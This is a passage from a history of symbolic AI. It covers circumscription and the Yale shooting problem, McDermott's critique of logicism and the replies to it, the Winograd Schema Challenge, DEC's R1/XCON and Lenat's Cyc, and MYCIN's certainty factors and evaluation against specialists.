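Suppose the program is told only that Joe is a bird. If it also assumes that there are no more ostriches, penguins and dead things than its facts require, Joe is none of these, so it concludes from line 1 that he can fly. Then somebody adds that Joe is an ostrich. It follows from line 3 that he is prevented from flying, and from line 6 that he can't fly. The program drops its first conclusion, although nobody deleted a sentence. Someone can later add a line about casts, and it will affect only birds that the program's facts imply are wearing one.

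This handles Minsky's example, but someone still has to decide what the program may adjust while it minimizes. If the program treats which birds can fly as fixed, then any bird that can't fly, for any reason, counts as prevented, and the program can no longer conclude anything about Joe. McCarthy therefore let "canfly" vary too. He wanted general rules for such choices so that the programmer wouldn't have to make them separately for each problem, but he didn't have any yet.

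### The Yale shooting problem

Circumscription also seemed to solve the frame problem, the need to state everything that an action does not change. A single default could replace all those statements: whatever is true before an action is still true afterward, unless the action is an exception for that fact. The program then assumes as few exceptions as possible.

In 1986 Steve Hanks and McDermott, both at Yale, published a very small example in which this goes wrong. Fred is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at Fred. The program has the default and three other facts:

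- Fred is alive at the start.
- After the loading, the gun is loaded.
- If the gun is loaded at the time of the shot, Fred is dead afterward, and the shot is an exception to the default that Fred stays alive.

Everyone expects Fred to die. But two different stories fit the facts with as few exceptions as possible:

| | Expected story | Other story |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
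| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| Exception | the shot ends Fred's life | the gun becomes unloaded during the wait |

In the second story, the gun becomes unloaded while nobody touches it, which counts as one exception. The shot is now harmless, so Fred survives and the program doesn't need an exception for his death. Neither exception can simply be dropped. If the gun stays loaded during the wait, the shot kills Fred, which brings back the other exception. Since neither set of exceptions contains the other, circumscription allows both stories, and the program can conclude only that Fred died or the gun became unloaded. Hanks and McDermott showed that the other main nonmonotonic logics had the same problem.

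McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, uses a similar example from his colleague Vladimir Lifschitz to explain what is missing. A robot tries to put block A on block B, and then B on block C. If the first move succeeds, the second fails, because B now has a block on top. The program should conclude that the first move succeeds. But "if the first succeeds, the second fails" is logically equivalent to "they don't both succeed", which doesn't distinguish between the two moves. There is therefore a second minimal model, in which the first move fails for no reason and the second succeeds. No method that considers only which models satisfy the sentences can choose between these models, because the sentences contain no information about what causes what.

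### Repairs

Several researchers proposed making the program put off exceptions as long as possible. It would then go through the events in order, find no need for anything to change during the wait, and conclude that the gun is still loaded and Fred dies.

In *Rigor mortis*, Birnbaum (1991) describes a variation in which this repair fails. If the program learns that Fred survived, it concludes that the gun became unloaded in the last split second before the shot. A person who knew that everyone had left the room for 20 minutes would instead guess that somebody had unloaded the gun then. Birnbaum thought that people expect Fred to die because they prefer explanations in which events have known causes, and that they become less sure if, say, a hundred years pass between the loading and the shot.

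Other repairs put causes into the logic. Lifschitz, for example, had the program minimize causes of change rather than the changes themselves. The facts include effects for loading and shooting but none for waiting, so the program concludes that the gun stays loaded during the wait.

Reiter's 1991 treatment of the frame problem became the standard one for the situation calculus, and the program that uses it needs only ordinary deduction. For each property that can change, the programmer writes a single sentence with every way to make it true and every way to make it false. With do(a, s) for the situation after action a in situation s, and ignoring the fact that a shot empties the gun, the sentences are:

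- loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload)
- alive(do(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

The first sentence implies that the gun is loaded after the loading and stays loaded during the wait, because waiting is not unloading. The second implies that Fred is dead after the shot, so the other story is impossible. The robot with 100 changeable properties and 20 actions now needs 100 such sentences, while the naive description had 1,940 statements about what stays the same.

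Reiter called this a simple solution "sometimes". It works only if the programmer knows everything that can change each property, and, like Chapman's TWEAK, it has trouble with indirect effects. If the program is told that Fred survived, its sentences contradict the report, and it can't suggest that somebody unloaded the gun unseen. The solution also still relies on the assumption that nothing else unloads guns. A person now makes that assumption when writing the sentence, or a program makes it when assembling the sentence from a list of effects. To add a new way for a gun to become unloaded, someone has to replace the sentence, whereas McCarthy had hoped that users could add another.

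### McDermott recants

McDermott had helped invent nonmonotonic logic and had promoted Hayes's project to formalize everyday physics. In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), he concluded that the logicists had made little progress and that this was no accident.

McDermott set out the logicists' argument as follows. Programs need a great deal of knowledge, which they have to represent somehow. People can and should write this knowledge down before they write the programs, as Hayes had urged. The notation needs a precise account of what its expressions mean, and logic has the only one available. McDermott thought the argument also depended on a premise that logicists rarely stated, that much of reasoning is deduction or close to it. He now thought this premise was false, writing that "very few interesting inferences are deductions."

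Somebody who sees an empty soda cup may conclude that a person drank the soda. But from the rule "If somebody drinks the soda, the cup will be empty", one can't deduce that somebody drank the soda just because the cup is empty. People also rarely prove that a plan will work before they adopt it.

McDermott considered six defenses. In three of them, logicists accept that people do much besides deduce, but argue that the sentences are still worth writing. One is that deduction may be a useful idealization, as in Nilsson's comparison with frictionless mechanics. Another is that the real product may be the vocabulary, a well-chosen set of concepts that any program could use. The third, which McDermott called the "queen of the sciences" defense, appeals to the role of mathematics in other sciences. The problem with all three is that logicists tested their sentences by checking whether obvious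 conclusions followed by deduction. If people mostly reach those conclusions in other ways, passing this test doesn't show that the sentences are right.

The other defenses try to make up for what deduction lacks:

- **Metatheory.** A second set of sentences could tell the program which inferences to make. McDermott objected that there was nothing to say about this in general. Anyone who writes metatheories of unlimited power "might as well admit that we are programming after all".
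- **Deducto-technology.** Prolog and similar tools are useful. But McDermott thought that this was a success for a programming technique, which people often mistook for a success of logic.
- **Nonmonotonic logic.** It was supposed to extend deduction to ordinary conclusions. In the shooting problem, a handful of sentences had given a result that their authors did not expect, and in general no procedure can compute what follows from such sentences.

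McDermott did not welcome this conclusion. He thought that if knowledge can't be specified apart from its use, researchers have little alternative to writing programs and finding out what knowledge those programs need, as the scruffies did.

### The replies

The journal *Computational Intelligence* published the paper with responses from other researchers. McCarthy's notes for his own reply survive as *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He accepted the first three defenses but thought researchers still had to understand how people set up an idealization, a process that is only partly deductive. He agreed that metatheory was no defense, because the original theory has to be right too. He considered logic programming a good clue but not enough. He was confident about nonmonotonic logic because his group had already produced two solutions to "Fred's death". Formalized nonmonotonic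 reasoning was then less than ten years old. McCarthy thought the only way to beat the logicists was to find a much better method that wasn't "just logic in disguise".

He also conceded that nobody had yet succeeded in writing down what people know apart from how they use it, because nobody had a general enough formalism. He even thought Hayes's account of everyday physics was on the wrong track. People can measure a building's height by dropping a barometer from the roof and timing the fall, since the height is half the acceleration of gravity times the square of the time. But they need common sense to see that this formula applies and to know when to start and stop the watch.

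*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), another set of unsigned notes in McCarthy's files, gives a better answer to McDermott's main premise. It argues that what matters is which inferences a program can usefully carry out by deduction, rather than which inferences are deductions. Someone who has never studied geometry may see from a picture, without deducing it, that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. Euclid's work makes it possible for a program to deduce this. The notes add that each such advance took years of foundational work, which is a fair reason for patience but doesn't show that common sense can be formalized as geometry was.

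Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared McDermott to disillusioned Communists and defrocked priests, but conceded that he was too reasonable to have become "more antilogical than the most illogical scruffie". Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought he had not gone far enough, and compared him to a child who has learned that there is no Santa Claus and doesn't want to believe it. They wanted to keep logic for showing people that a line of reasoning is sound, but argued that it doesn't help to find that line or to choose between two sound ones. They also rejected the plan to write down the knowledge first, because builders of expert systems usually discover what is missing when an expert watches the program make a mistake.

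Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed with most of the critique but thought that McDermott had given up too much. He argued that reasoning is an action, so it should be rational like any other. Infinitely many conclusions follow from an agent's beliefs, and nearly all of them are a waste of time. Which ones are worth drawing depends on what the agent wants, so one agent can be brilliant and another with the same beliefs useless. Doyle treated a default as a preference for making a particular assumption, which a program can act on without the uncomputable machinery. He kept the logicists' habit of specifying knowledge before programming, but wanted to specify preferences and plans as well as facts.

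Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, thought that all six defenses missed the main problem, the inconsistency of knowledge from many sources. Experts on the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant had many small theories about it. One implies that the plant is safe on July 1, 1987, and another implies that it isn't. Deduction works well within each theory but can't settle which one to trust. Hewitt wanted to use debate and negotiation for that.

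Combining the theories makes things worse because they may contradict each other, and in ordinary logic a program can prove anything from one contradiction. For example, the combined theory might contain both "the plant is safe" and "the plant is not safe". From the first statement, it follows that the plant is safe or the moon is made of cheese. Since the second statement rules out the plant being safe, it follows that the moon is made of cheese. The same steps would prove any other statement.

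### Birnbaum on Nilsson

Birnbaum developed this objection against *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, in which Nils Nilsson restated the case for logic in 1991. Nilsson argued that a machine does not believe that all boxes are green just because its memory contains a formula with the words "box" and "green" in it, and that the designer has to explain what the formula means. In the logicists' account, sentences get their meaning from their models, the possible situations in which they are all true. Contradictory sentences have no models, so on this theory, Birnbaum pointed out, a knowledge base with one contradiction among its thousands of sentences is as meaningless as gibberish. Yet people's beliefs surely contain contradictions and are still meaningful.

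According to Birnbaum, McCarthy responded at a 1987 workshop by proposing to qualify every belief with "unless something is abnormal", combine the conflicting theories, and assume as little abnormality as possible. This restores consistency, but it had proved hard to work out what three or four such sentences about Fred implied. Birnbaum saw no prospect of doing so for a large knowledge base, whose designer would know that the beliefs had a meaning but not what it was.

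Birnbaum preferred the view that a belief gets its meaning from what it does in a mind, including the inferences a person actually draws from it. He granted that logicists had drawn attention to the content of knowledge, and that declarative knowledge is the best-known way to let one fact serve many purposes. But he argued that Nilsson had offered a false choice, because a fact can be useful for many purposes without being independent of all of them. He also objected that Nilsson counted STRIPS among the logicists' answers to the frame problem, although it handles change outside the logic.

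### Notation or deduction?

Most of these objections are to deduction as a model of thought, not to logic as a notation. The conclusion that somebody drank the soda is easy to write in logic even though a program can't deduce it from the empty cup. The same is true of choosing a plan, ignoring irrelevant conclusions, and deciding which of two theories to trust. *McDermott's discussion of NLP*, a set of notes on his later views, criticizes McDermott for the common mistake of assuming that symbolic sentences allow only deductive reasoning. In one example, readers of "He saw a monkey with yellow tail feathers" tend to think the monkey has feathers, even though they know monkeys don't. They reach this reading by following a familiar pattern of language, but a program could still store it as a logical sentence.

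Minsky's point about nearness applies to the notation itself, because first-order logic has no natural way to express that something is roughly or usually true. Circumscription can express "usually", but only crudely and without degrees. Contradictions are more a problem for the theory of what the notation means than for its use, since a program can keep conflicting theories separate and reason within one at a time.

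Logicists could therefore keep their logical language and give up the claim that thinking is mostly deduction. But they would lose much of the generality they had hoped for. McCarthy expected his advice taker to become general because one reasoning method could use any sentence typed into it. If each kind of inference needs its own procedure, someone has to build those procedures and decide when to use them, which is most of what the scruffies had argued.

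### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a logicist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test based on Winograd's sentence about the councilmen who refuse a permit. Each question is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun and a word that, if changed, reverses the answer. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque thought people would answer without effort, while a machine would need to know something about trophies and suitcases and reason from that knowledge. In a 2016 competition, the best program got 58% right, not far above chance.

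Language models, which learn to predict words from large amounts of text, then quickly passed the test without being given common-sense facts written in logic. By 2019 one of them, after training on many similar questions, got about 90%, close to human scores. Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including the logicists Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, titled a later review *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

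The result is strong evidence against the view that a machine can answer such questions only if people first write the knowledge down. It is weaker evidence about whether machines can reason, because the questions turned out to be easier than Levesque intended. In some, one answer is more closely associated with the surrounding words. Researchers built a larger set, WinoGrande, and filtered out many such questions. The same type of model scored 79% on it, compared with 94% for people, though later models have narrowed that gap.

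The logicists also asked whether common sense can be written as sentences that people can read, correct and reuse, and a high score doesn't answer that question. A language model that answers the trophy question correctly contains the relevant knowledge in some form, but nobody can find the sentence about suitcases and amend it. The result doesn't refute Moore either. A model that solves his puzzle by writing "if B is green …, and if it isn't …" is reasoning by cases in English, which he would have counted as logic.

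By 2025 the best models had also mastered most of the older multiple-choice tests of common sense. *Global PIQA*, a test from that year, contains everyday physical questions in more than 100 languages, written by speakers of those languages. Many involve local food, tools and customs. The best models did well overall, but their accuracy fell by as much as 37 percentage points in some languages with little text online. Local knowledge is a difficulty for logicists too, because they planned to write down what everybody knows, and much of what people in one place find too obvious to mention is unknown elsewhere.

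## How far did hand-built knowledge scale?

Logicists and scruffies both expected people to supply a program's knowledge, but the programs of the 1970s contained little. SHRDLU covered a table of blocks, and SAM covered a few situations such as restaurants. Two later projects show what happens when hand-written knowledge grows to thousands or millions of items. R1, later called XCON, configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large American manufacturer. Lenat's Cyc project aimed to cover what everybody knows.

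### How R1 configured a computer

DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Employees called technical editors checked each order, looked for missing parts and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. DEC had tried several times to automate this work and failed. In December 1978 it turned to Carnegie Mellon University, where John McDermott (1981), who tells the story in *The Formative Years*, offered to build a prototype. (He is not the Drew McDermott who gave up on logicism.)

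R1 has a working memory, which describes the components on the order and the configuration so far, and a large set of rules. Each rule has conditions and actions. The program compares all the rules with its working memory, picks one whose conditions are met, and carries out that rule's actions. The actions change the working memory, so different rules match on the next cycle.

One rule concerns modules, which are sets of circuit boards, and backplanes, the rows of slots they plug into. Slightly shortened, it reads:

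- **If** the current task is to put modules into backplanes, and the program has chosen a module, and the module is a multiplexer for terminals, and it has no panel space yet, and a suitable backplane has enough free slots,
- **then** start checking for panel space.

Suppose a second rule inserts any chosen module when a suitable backplane has enough free slots. If the module is a multiplexer, both rules match. McDermott (1980) explains in *R1* that the program then uses the rule that has all of the other's conditions and at least one more, on the assumption that somebody wrote it for this special case. The program therefore checks the panel before it inserts the module.

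McDermott had expected to need additional rules to reject bad partial configurations, but he didn't. The program can place components in a sequence that never requires it to undo a step, as long as it knows enough to choose each step correctly. A typical customer order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three options each. That makes 3^1,000 possible sequences, a number with 478 digits, and R1 searched almost none of them. This is excellent evidence for the scruffies' claim that specific knowledge can replace search. But the task was unusually convenient, because the current state was enough to determine the right next step. A chess player can't be sure of the right move by looking at the current position.

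### From 250 rules to 6,200

The prototype took three person-months and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had three times as many rules, so the special cases had required twice as many rules as the basic task.

Most of this knowledge came from R1's mistakes. The experts could describe the main stages of the work, but they remembered the details only when they saw R1 get something wrong. An expert who explained one mistake usually mentioned several related facts, and McDermott wrote rules for those too. For two parts of the task, he wrote ordinary code instead of rules because the experts swore, wrongly, that they had told him everything.

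In the fall of 1979, six experts checked R1's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, so at least 38 of the orders (76%) were correct, just above the 75% that McDermott had promised. Ten of the mistakes concerned details finer than those the human editors worked out. DEC began using R1 regularly in January 1980, and people expected it to get 90% of orders right before long.

From May to December, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders R1 configured. Roughly a fifth of the problems were false alarms, and another fifth came from errors in the input. The rest, affecting about 24% of orders, were real faults in R1's rules or its descriptions of components. McDermott concluded that R1 was still a very inexperienced configurer after its 50-order test, because those orders were a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

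The task also changed. R1 was built partly to complete incomplete orders, but a manager at an assembly plant complained when it did so. The plant preferred to assemble what it could while somebody asked the customer about the rest. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, so R1 needed about 50 more rules to configure them either as completed orders or as they stood.

| Date | Rules | What had happened |
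|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | special cases added |
| June 1980 | 500 | complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | new abilities and corrections |
| 1984 | 2,500 | DEC in charge, more computer models |
| 1987 | 6,200 | about half the rules changing each year |

XCON, as DEC called it, became much more reliable. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, with a reported accuracy of 95–98%. In 1989 Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor of DEC put the net return from XCON and its related programs at more than $40 million a year. O'Connor had been R1's main sponsor inside the company, so the estimate is not neutral, and nobody knows how well DEC would have managed without the program. But DEC kept paying people to maintain it for years, which it would have had little reason to do if the program were only a showpiece.

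### The cost of keeping rules up to date

In *R1 And Beyond* (1984), Stephen Polit of DEC wrote that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's first maintenance group was mostly engineers with no AI expertise, and it needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. DEC then set up a training program with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

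Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly hard to change. If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, the staff have to revise about a dozen every working day.

Part of this work was unavoidable because DEC kept bringing out new products, and any program for the same job would have needed the new facts. The rest came from interactions between rules. In principle, programmers can add a rule without touching the others, and McDermott reported that this had gone well in the early years. But whether a rule fires depends on which other rules fit at the same time. If a new rule has one more condition than an old one, it fires instead of the old one whenever both fit, even if whoever wrote it had never seen the old one.

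The 1980 rewrite of R1 gives some idea of how much clutter builds up. McDermott's group spent four person-months on it and removed about 250 rules, although the new version could do more. About 100 of those rules tested whether a subtask was finished, which turned out to be unnecessary. The group eliminated another 150 or so by merging duplicates, finding generalizations and simplifying strategies. McDermott expected R1 to need at least one more rewrite.

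DEC rebuilt XCON in a new language, RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit"), which required programmers to state the problem-solving steps that the old rules had left unstated. Neumann's *Configuration Expert Systems* compared XCON with three other configuration programs and concluded that configuration tasks need an architecture very different from conventional rules.

### The theory behind Cyc

XCON was a commercial success that contained only facts about DEC's computers. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) explained why they thought such programs worked and what going further would take. Feigenbaum had helped build DENDRAL, which inferred the structures of molecules.

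Their knowledge principle holds that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of its specific knowledge of the subject. DENDRAL was their best example. For the formula C20H43N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone allow about 43 million structures. Facts about chemical valence cut this to 15 million, and rules for reading mass-spectrometer data cut it to 1.3 million. Adding rules for nuclear magnetic resonance data left only one structure. They also proposed a bolder hypothesis, that intelligence requires no sophisticated reasoning methods beyond those researchers already have. On this view, strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge that people can write down.

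The breadth hypothesis concerns how programs handle problems outside their specialty. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. If a milling machine has a hole through its base plate, a factory scheduling program will not infer that the machine can still handle large parts but that small ones would fall through. People cope with such surprises by falling back on more general knowledge or by finding an analogy in a distant subject. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less evidence for this hypothesis than for the first.

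They also warned that "premature mathematization keeps Nature's surprises hidden." They wanted researchers to build large programs that could surprise them, and to revise their ideas when that happened. They accused AI researchers who wanted elegant theories of envying physics, and pointed out that biochemists design drugs with crude rules of thumb even though the exact equations exist. They expected AI to become neater eventually, in layers, but thought that working on this in 1987 was a waste of time. They considered "If only our neural net were big enough" an idle wish.

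Lenat concluded from his own programs that learning couldn't come first. AM started with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb, and made many discoveries before it stopped finding new ones. The same happened with its successor, Eurisko. He blamed how little knowledge the programs started with. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore proposed to write a large knowledge base by hand, then let the program learn mostly by reading, and finally have it do its own research.

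They estimated that the first stage would take under a million frames, about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. One of their three estimates of size multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, which gives 900,000. Another, from Minsky, assumed that a person stores four long-term memories an hour until adulthood, which gives 800,000 over their figure of 200,000 hours. These two results are close, but each depends on a guess that could easily be off by a factor of ten.

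The staff worked through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence and wrote down what the author had assumed readers already knew. If an article mentioned that smelters consume coke to turn ore into metal, they would enter that coke and ore must be worth less than metal, then generalize that the products of commercial processes are worth more than the inputs. Lenat did not think success was likely. In the profile *Doug Lenat*, he describes the kind of opportunity worth taking as a "2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works".

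### An assertion, a context and an inference

Cyc's builders began with frames but moved toward CycL, a language close to first-order logic. Lenat (1995) gives some typical assertions in English, among them that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. In simplified CycL, a question about the first might use these sentences:

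1. `(isa Meal27 Breakfast)`
2. `(genls Breakfast EatingEvent)`
3. `(performedBy Meal27 Ann)`
4. `(implies (and (isa ?e EatingEvent) (performedBy ?e ?x)) (awakeDuring ?x ?e))`

The word "genls" means that everything of the first kind is also of the second kind, so every breakfast is an eating event. If somebody asks whether Ann was awake during Meal27, Cyc first infers from sentences 1 and 2 that Meal27 is an eating event. Together with sentence 3, this satisfies the conditions of sentence 4, with Meal27 as ?e and Ann as ?x, so Cyc concludes that she was awake.

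Each assertion belongs to a context, which Cyc's builders call a microtheory. Sentence 4 would suit a context for everyday life. A context for hospitals could instead include the assertion that a patient with a feeding tube may be asleep. The two would contradict each other in the same context, but Cyc has to be consistent only within each context. Lenat and Feigenbaum compared this to physicists, who worked for decades with both a wave model and a particle model of light. The approach resembles Hewitt's picture of experts with many small theories, and it keeps one contradiction from spoiling the whole knowledge base. However, somebody has to decide where each assertion applies.

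The reasoning became less uniform too. A general theorem prover was far too slow for so many assertions, so the staff wrote special modules for common kinds of inference, eventually more than a thousand. Lenat later said they had switched the general prover off. Control strategies needed a great deal of engineering, contrary to the prediction in the 1987 paper that knowledge would be the only bottleneck.

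A well-known failure involved a story about a man named Fred who shaves in the morning. Cyc contained the assertion that people have no electrical parts. But Fred was holding an electric razor, and Cyc treated "Fred while shaving" as a thing that included the razor, so it asked whether he was still a person while shaving. The staff could fix this by adding or changing an assertion, but few people would have foreseen that a program needed it.

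### Forty years of Cyc

| Date | Size | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 plan | under 1 million frames | 200 person-years, $50 million |
| Late 1980s | about 500,000 entries | |
| 1995 | about 1 million assertions | about 100 person-years |
| 2006 | about 2.2 million assertions | |
| Mid-2020s | about 30 million assertions | about 2,000 person-years, $200 million |

In the late 1980s, the Cyc project expected to have ten times as many entries by mid-1990 and a hundred times as many, or about 50 million, by the end of 1994. It also expected that around then it would become cheaper for Cyc to learn mostly on its own. In 1995, Cyc had about a million assertions, and people were still writing them. These counts are not strictly comparable, because a frame can hold many assertions and one general assertion can replace many specific ones, but they show that the project fell far short of its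 forecasts.

Lenat and Feigenbaum didn't know whether writing knowledge by hand would slow down as the collection grew, because related entries are harder to find, or speed up, because people can copy and edit similar ones. By the table's figures, Cyc averaged about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 after that, though some of the later ones may have come from existing databases. Neither effect was large, so Cyc never reached a size that made adding more knowledge easy.

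Outsiders found it hard to judge what Cyc could do. In a 2015 review of research on common sense, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of its contents and abilities. The best-known outside comparison, the Project Halo pilot of 2003, covered only 70 pages of an advanced high-school chemistry course. Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid three teams to encode those pages in about four months. Their programs then had to answer new questions and justify the answers.

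All three did about as well as the median student, which was impressive for formal reasoning. Cycorp, the company that had taken over Cyc, scored lowest, so its head start in general knowledge gave it no visible advantage. This counts only a little against the breadth hypothesis, because an exam on a few chapters of chemistry rarely requires everyday knowledge. The cost is more telling, because the teams spent roughly $10,000 on each page of the textbook, and at that rate a 1,000-page book would cost $10 million.

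The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith had questioned the whole plan in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia", published in 1991 alongside a longer version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper. He objected that the two men went straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to a detailed engineering plan, with almost no theory in between. They assumed that common sense consists of explicit statements, but Smith doubted that a statement's meaning could be so independent of the situation and of how someone is using it. For example, knowing that a meeting starts at four is no use to an agent that can't tell when it is four. Smith thought intelligence depends on taking part in the world as well as describing it.

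Lenat and Feigenbaum answered objections of this kind empirically. They had already conceded in 1987 that nobody knew how to represent time, space or belief well, but they classed this as an engineering problem. Their staff would invent new notation whenever an encyclopedia or newspaper article required it. That is a reasonable way to find missing notation, but it does not test Smith's main doubt, because every repair is another explicit statement.

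In 2023, shortly before his death, Lenat made his last case for Cyc in "Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI", a paper he wrote with Marcus. They listed sixteen abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, including explaining its conclusions, weighing arguments for and against, and keeping track of contexts. They argued that language models were weak at many of these and that Cyc could help by checking a model's answers or generating true statements to train it on. The model could in turn translate text into CycL for people to review. This was a more modest role than Lenat had planned for Cyc in the 1980s, and the language model would do the reading instead of Cyc.

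Yuxi Liu concluded in a 2025 history, "Cyc: Obituary for the greatest monument to logical AI", that Cyc had failed by its own standard, because Lenat had repeatedly predicted that it would begin to learn by itself and it never did. Liu saw this as support for Richard Sutton's argument that built-in knowledge eventually loses to general methods that use more computing power.

### What limited the two programs

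Lenat's usual explanation was that Cyc did not have enough knowledge yet. This is hard to refute because nobody could measure what fraction of common sense it contained. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum had guessed that 20–50% of a million items would be enough, but Cyc passed that point without the predicted change. Language models are evidence for part of his explanation, since they have absorbed far more text than Cyc's staff could ever encode and handle a far wider range of subjects. But they learned from reading without the hand-written store of knowledge that his plan called for first. Lack of knowledge is an even weaker explanation for XCON's problems, because XCON eventually had enough for its job.

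The wrong representation better explains XCON's difficulties. One rewrite removed a third of its rules, and DEC also had to replace the language. For Cyc the evidence is mixed. Its builders moved from frames to logic, added contexts and wrote a thousand special reasoners, but none of this made it learn on its own. However, all of these changes still relied on explicit sentences, so they do not answer Smith's objection. Language models store what they learn in numerical weights, which suggests that he was right to doubt that common sense has to consist of such sentences. They fit his other claim less well, because they learned a great deal of common sense from text without taking part in the world.

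The cost of entering knowledge by hand affected XCON and Cyc differently. XCON's knowledge went out of date as DEC's products changed, but DEC could afford a dozen revisions a day because correct orders were worth millions of dollars. Cyc's common-sense facts, such as that water flows downhill, stayed true. Its assertions were also cheap by comparison, at under $7 each if the totals are right, but there was no limit to how many it might need. DEC's engineers could tell from an incorrect order exactly which rule to write next, while Cyc's staff relied mainly on encyclopedia articles and their own judgment to decide which common knowledge would matter.

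## Why did probability replace hand-set certainty scores?

XCON's knowledge was definite, since a module either fits a backplane or doesn't, but medical knowledge rarely is. MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis, became the main test of whether hand-written rules could handle uncertainty. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, began it at Stanford in the early 1970s with Bruce Buchanan of the DENDRAL group and the physician Stanley Cohen. DENDRAL's rules had needed no numbers, but the doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules kept saying that a finding "suggests" or "lends credence to" a conclusion, as Buchanan and Shortliffe recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* (1984). The group therefore gave most rules a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how strongly the evidence supports or counts against the conclusion.

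### How MYCIN reached a diagnosis

MYCIN eventually had about 500 rules. Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives this one as typical:

- **If** the organism is gram-negative (it doesn't keep a standard purple dye), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen),
- **then** there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides.

MYCIN works backward from a goal, whereas R1 worked forward from a customer's order. To identify an organism, MYCIN collects every rule with a conclusion about identity and tries them in turn. This rule requires the organism to be anaerobic, so the next goal is to find out whether it is, and MYCIN collects the rules about that. If no rule supplies the answer, MYCIN prompts the doctor for it.

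The doctor can ask MYCIN to explain its questions. In one consultation, the program prompts the doctor to say whether the lab added penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin, to a blood culture. When the doctor asks why, the program replies that this will help determine whether the organism is a contaminant. A second "why" produces the explanation that a contaminant would not be causing the disease, and a third produces the explanation that the program is determining which organisms to treat.

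When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, MYCIN combines them as a + b(1 − a). The second factor closes a fraction b of the gap between the first and certainty. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, in either order. If a rule's conditions are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the rule's factor by the certainty of the least certain condition. If the organism is definitely a gram-negative rod but anaerobic only with certainty 0.8, the rule above contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. MYCIN ignores conditions with a certainty of 0.2 or less.

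At first the program added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine favorable rules could bring the first total to 0.999, but a single unfavorable rule scored at 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199, just below the threshold. Around 1977 the group began dividing the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals, which gives 0.995 in this case.

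The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who was on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the MYCIN group to say whether they were modeling how doctors think or how doctors should think. They said they were doing neither and wanted a program that performed well. MYCIN did perform well, which was the standard by which scruffies judged a program.

### The test against specialists

Yu, Fagan and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), compared the program with people on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose the cases. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries MYCIN received. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all ten prescriptions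 for each case, without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases that missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
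| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

With only ten cases, a lead of two ratings over the best specialist means little. The judges also disagreed with one another. In one case, MYCIN failed to win a majority because four judges preferred two drugs, while the other four, like MYCIN, had prescribed penicillin alone. But the study is good evidence that a few hundred rules could match specialists on this narrow task.

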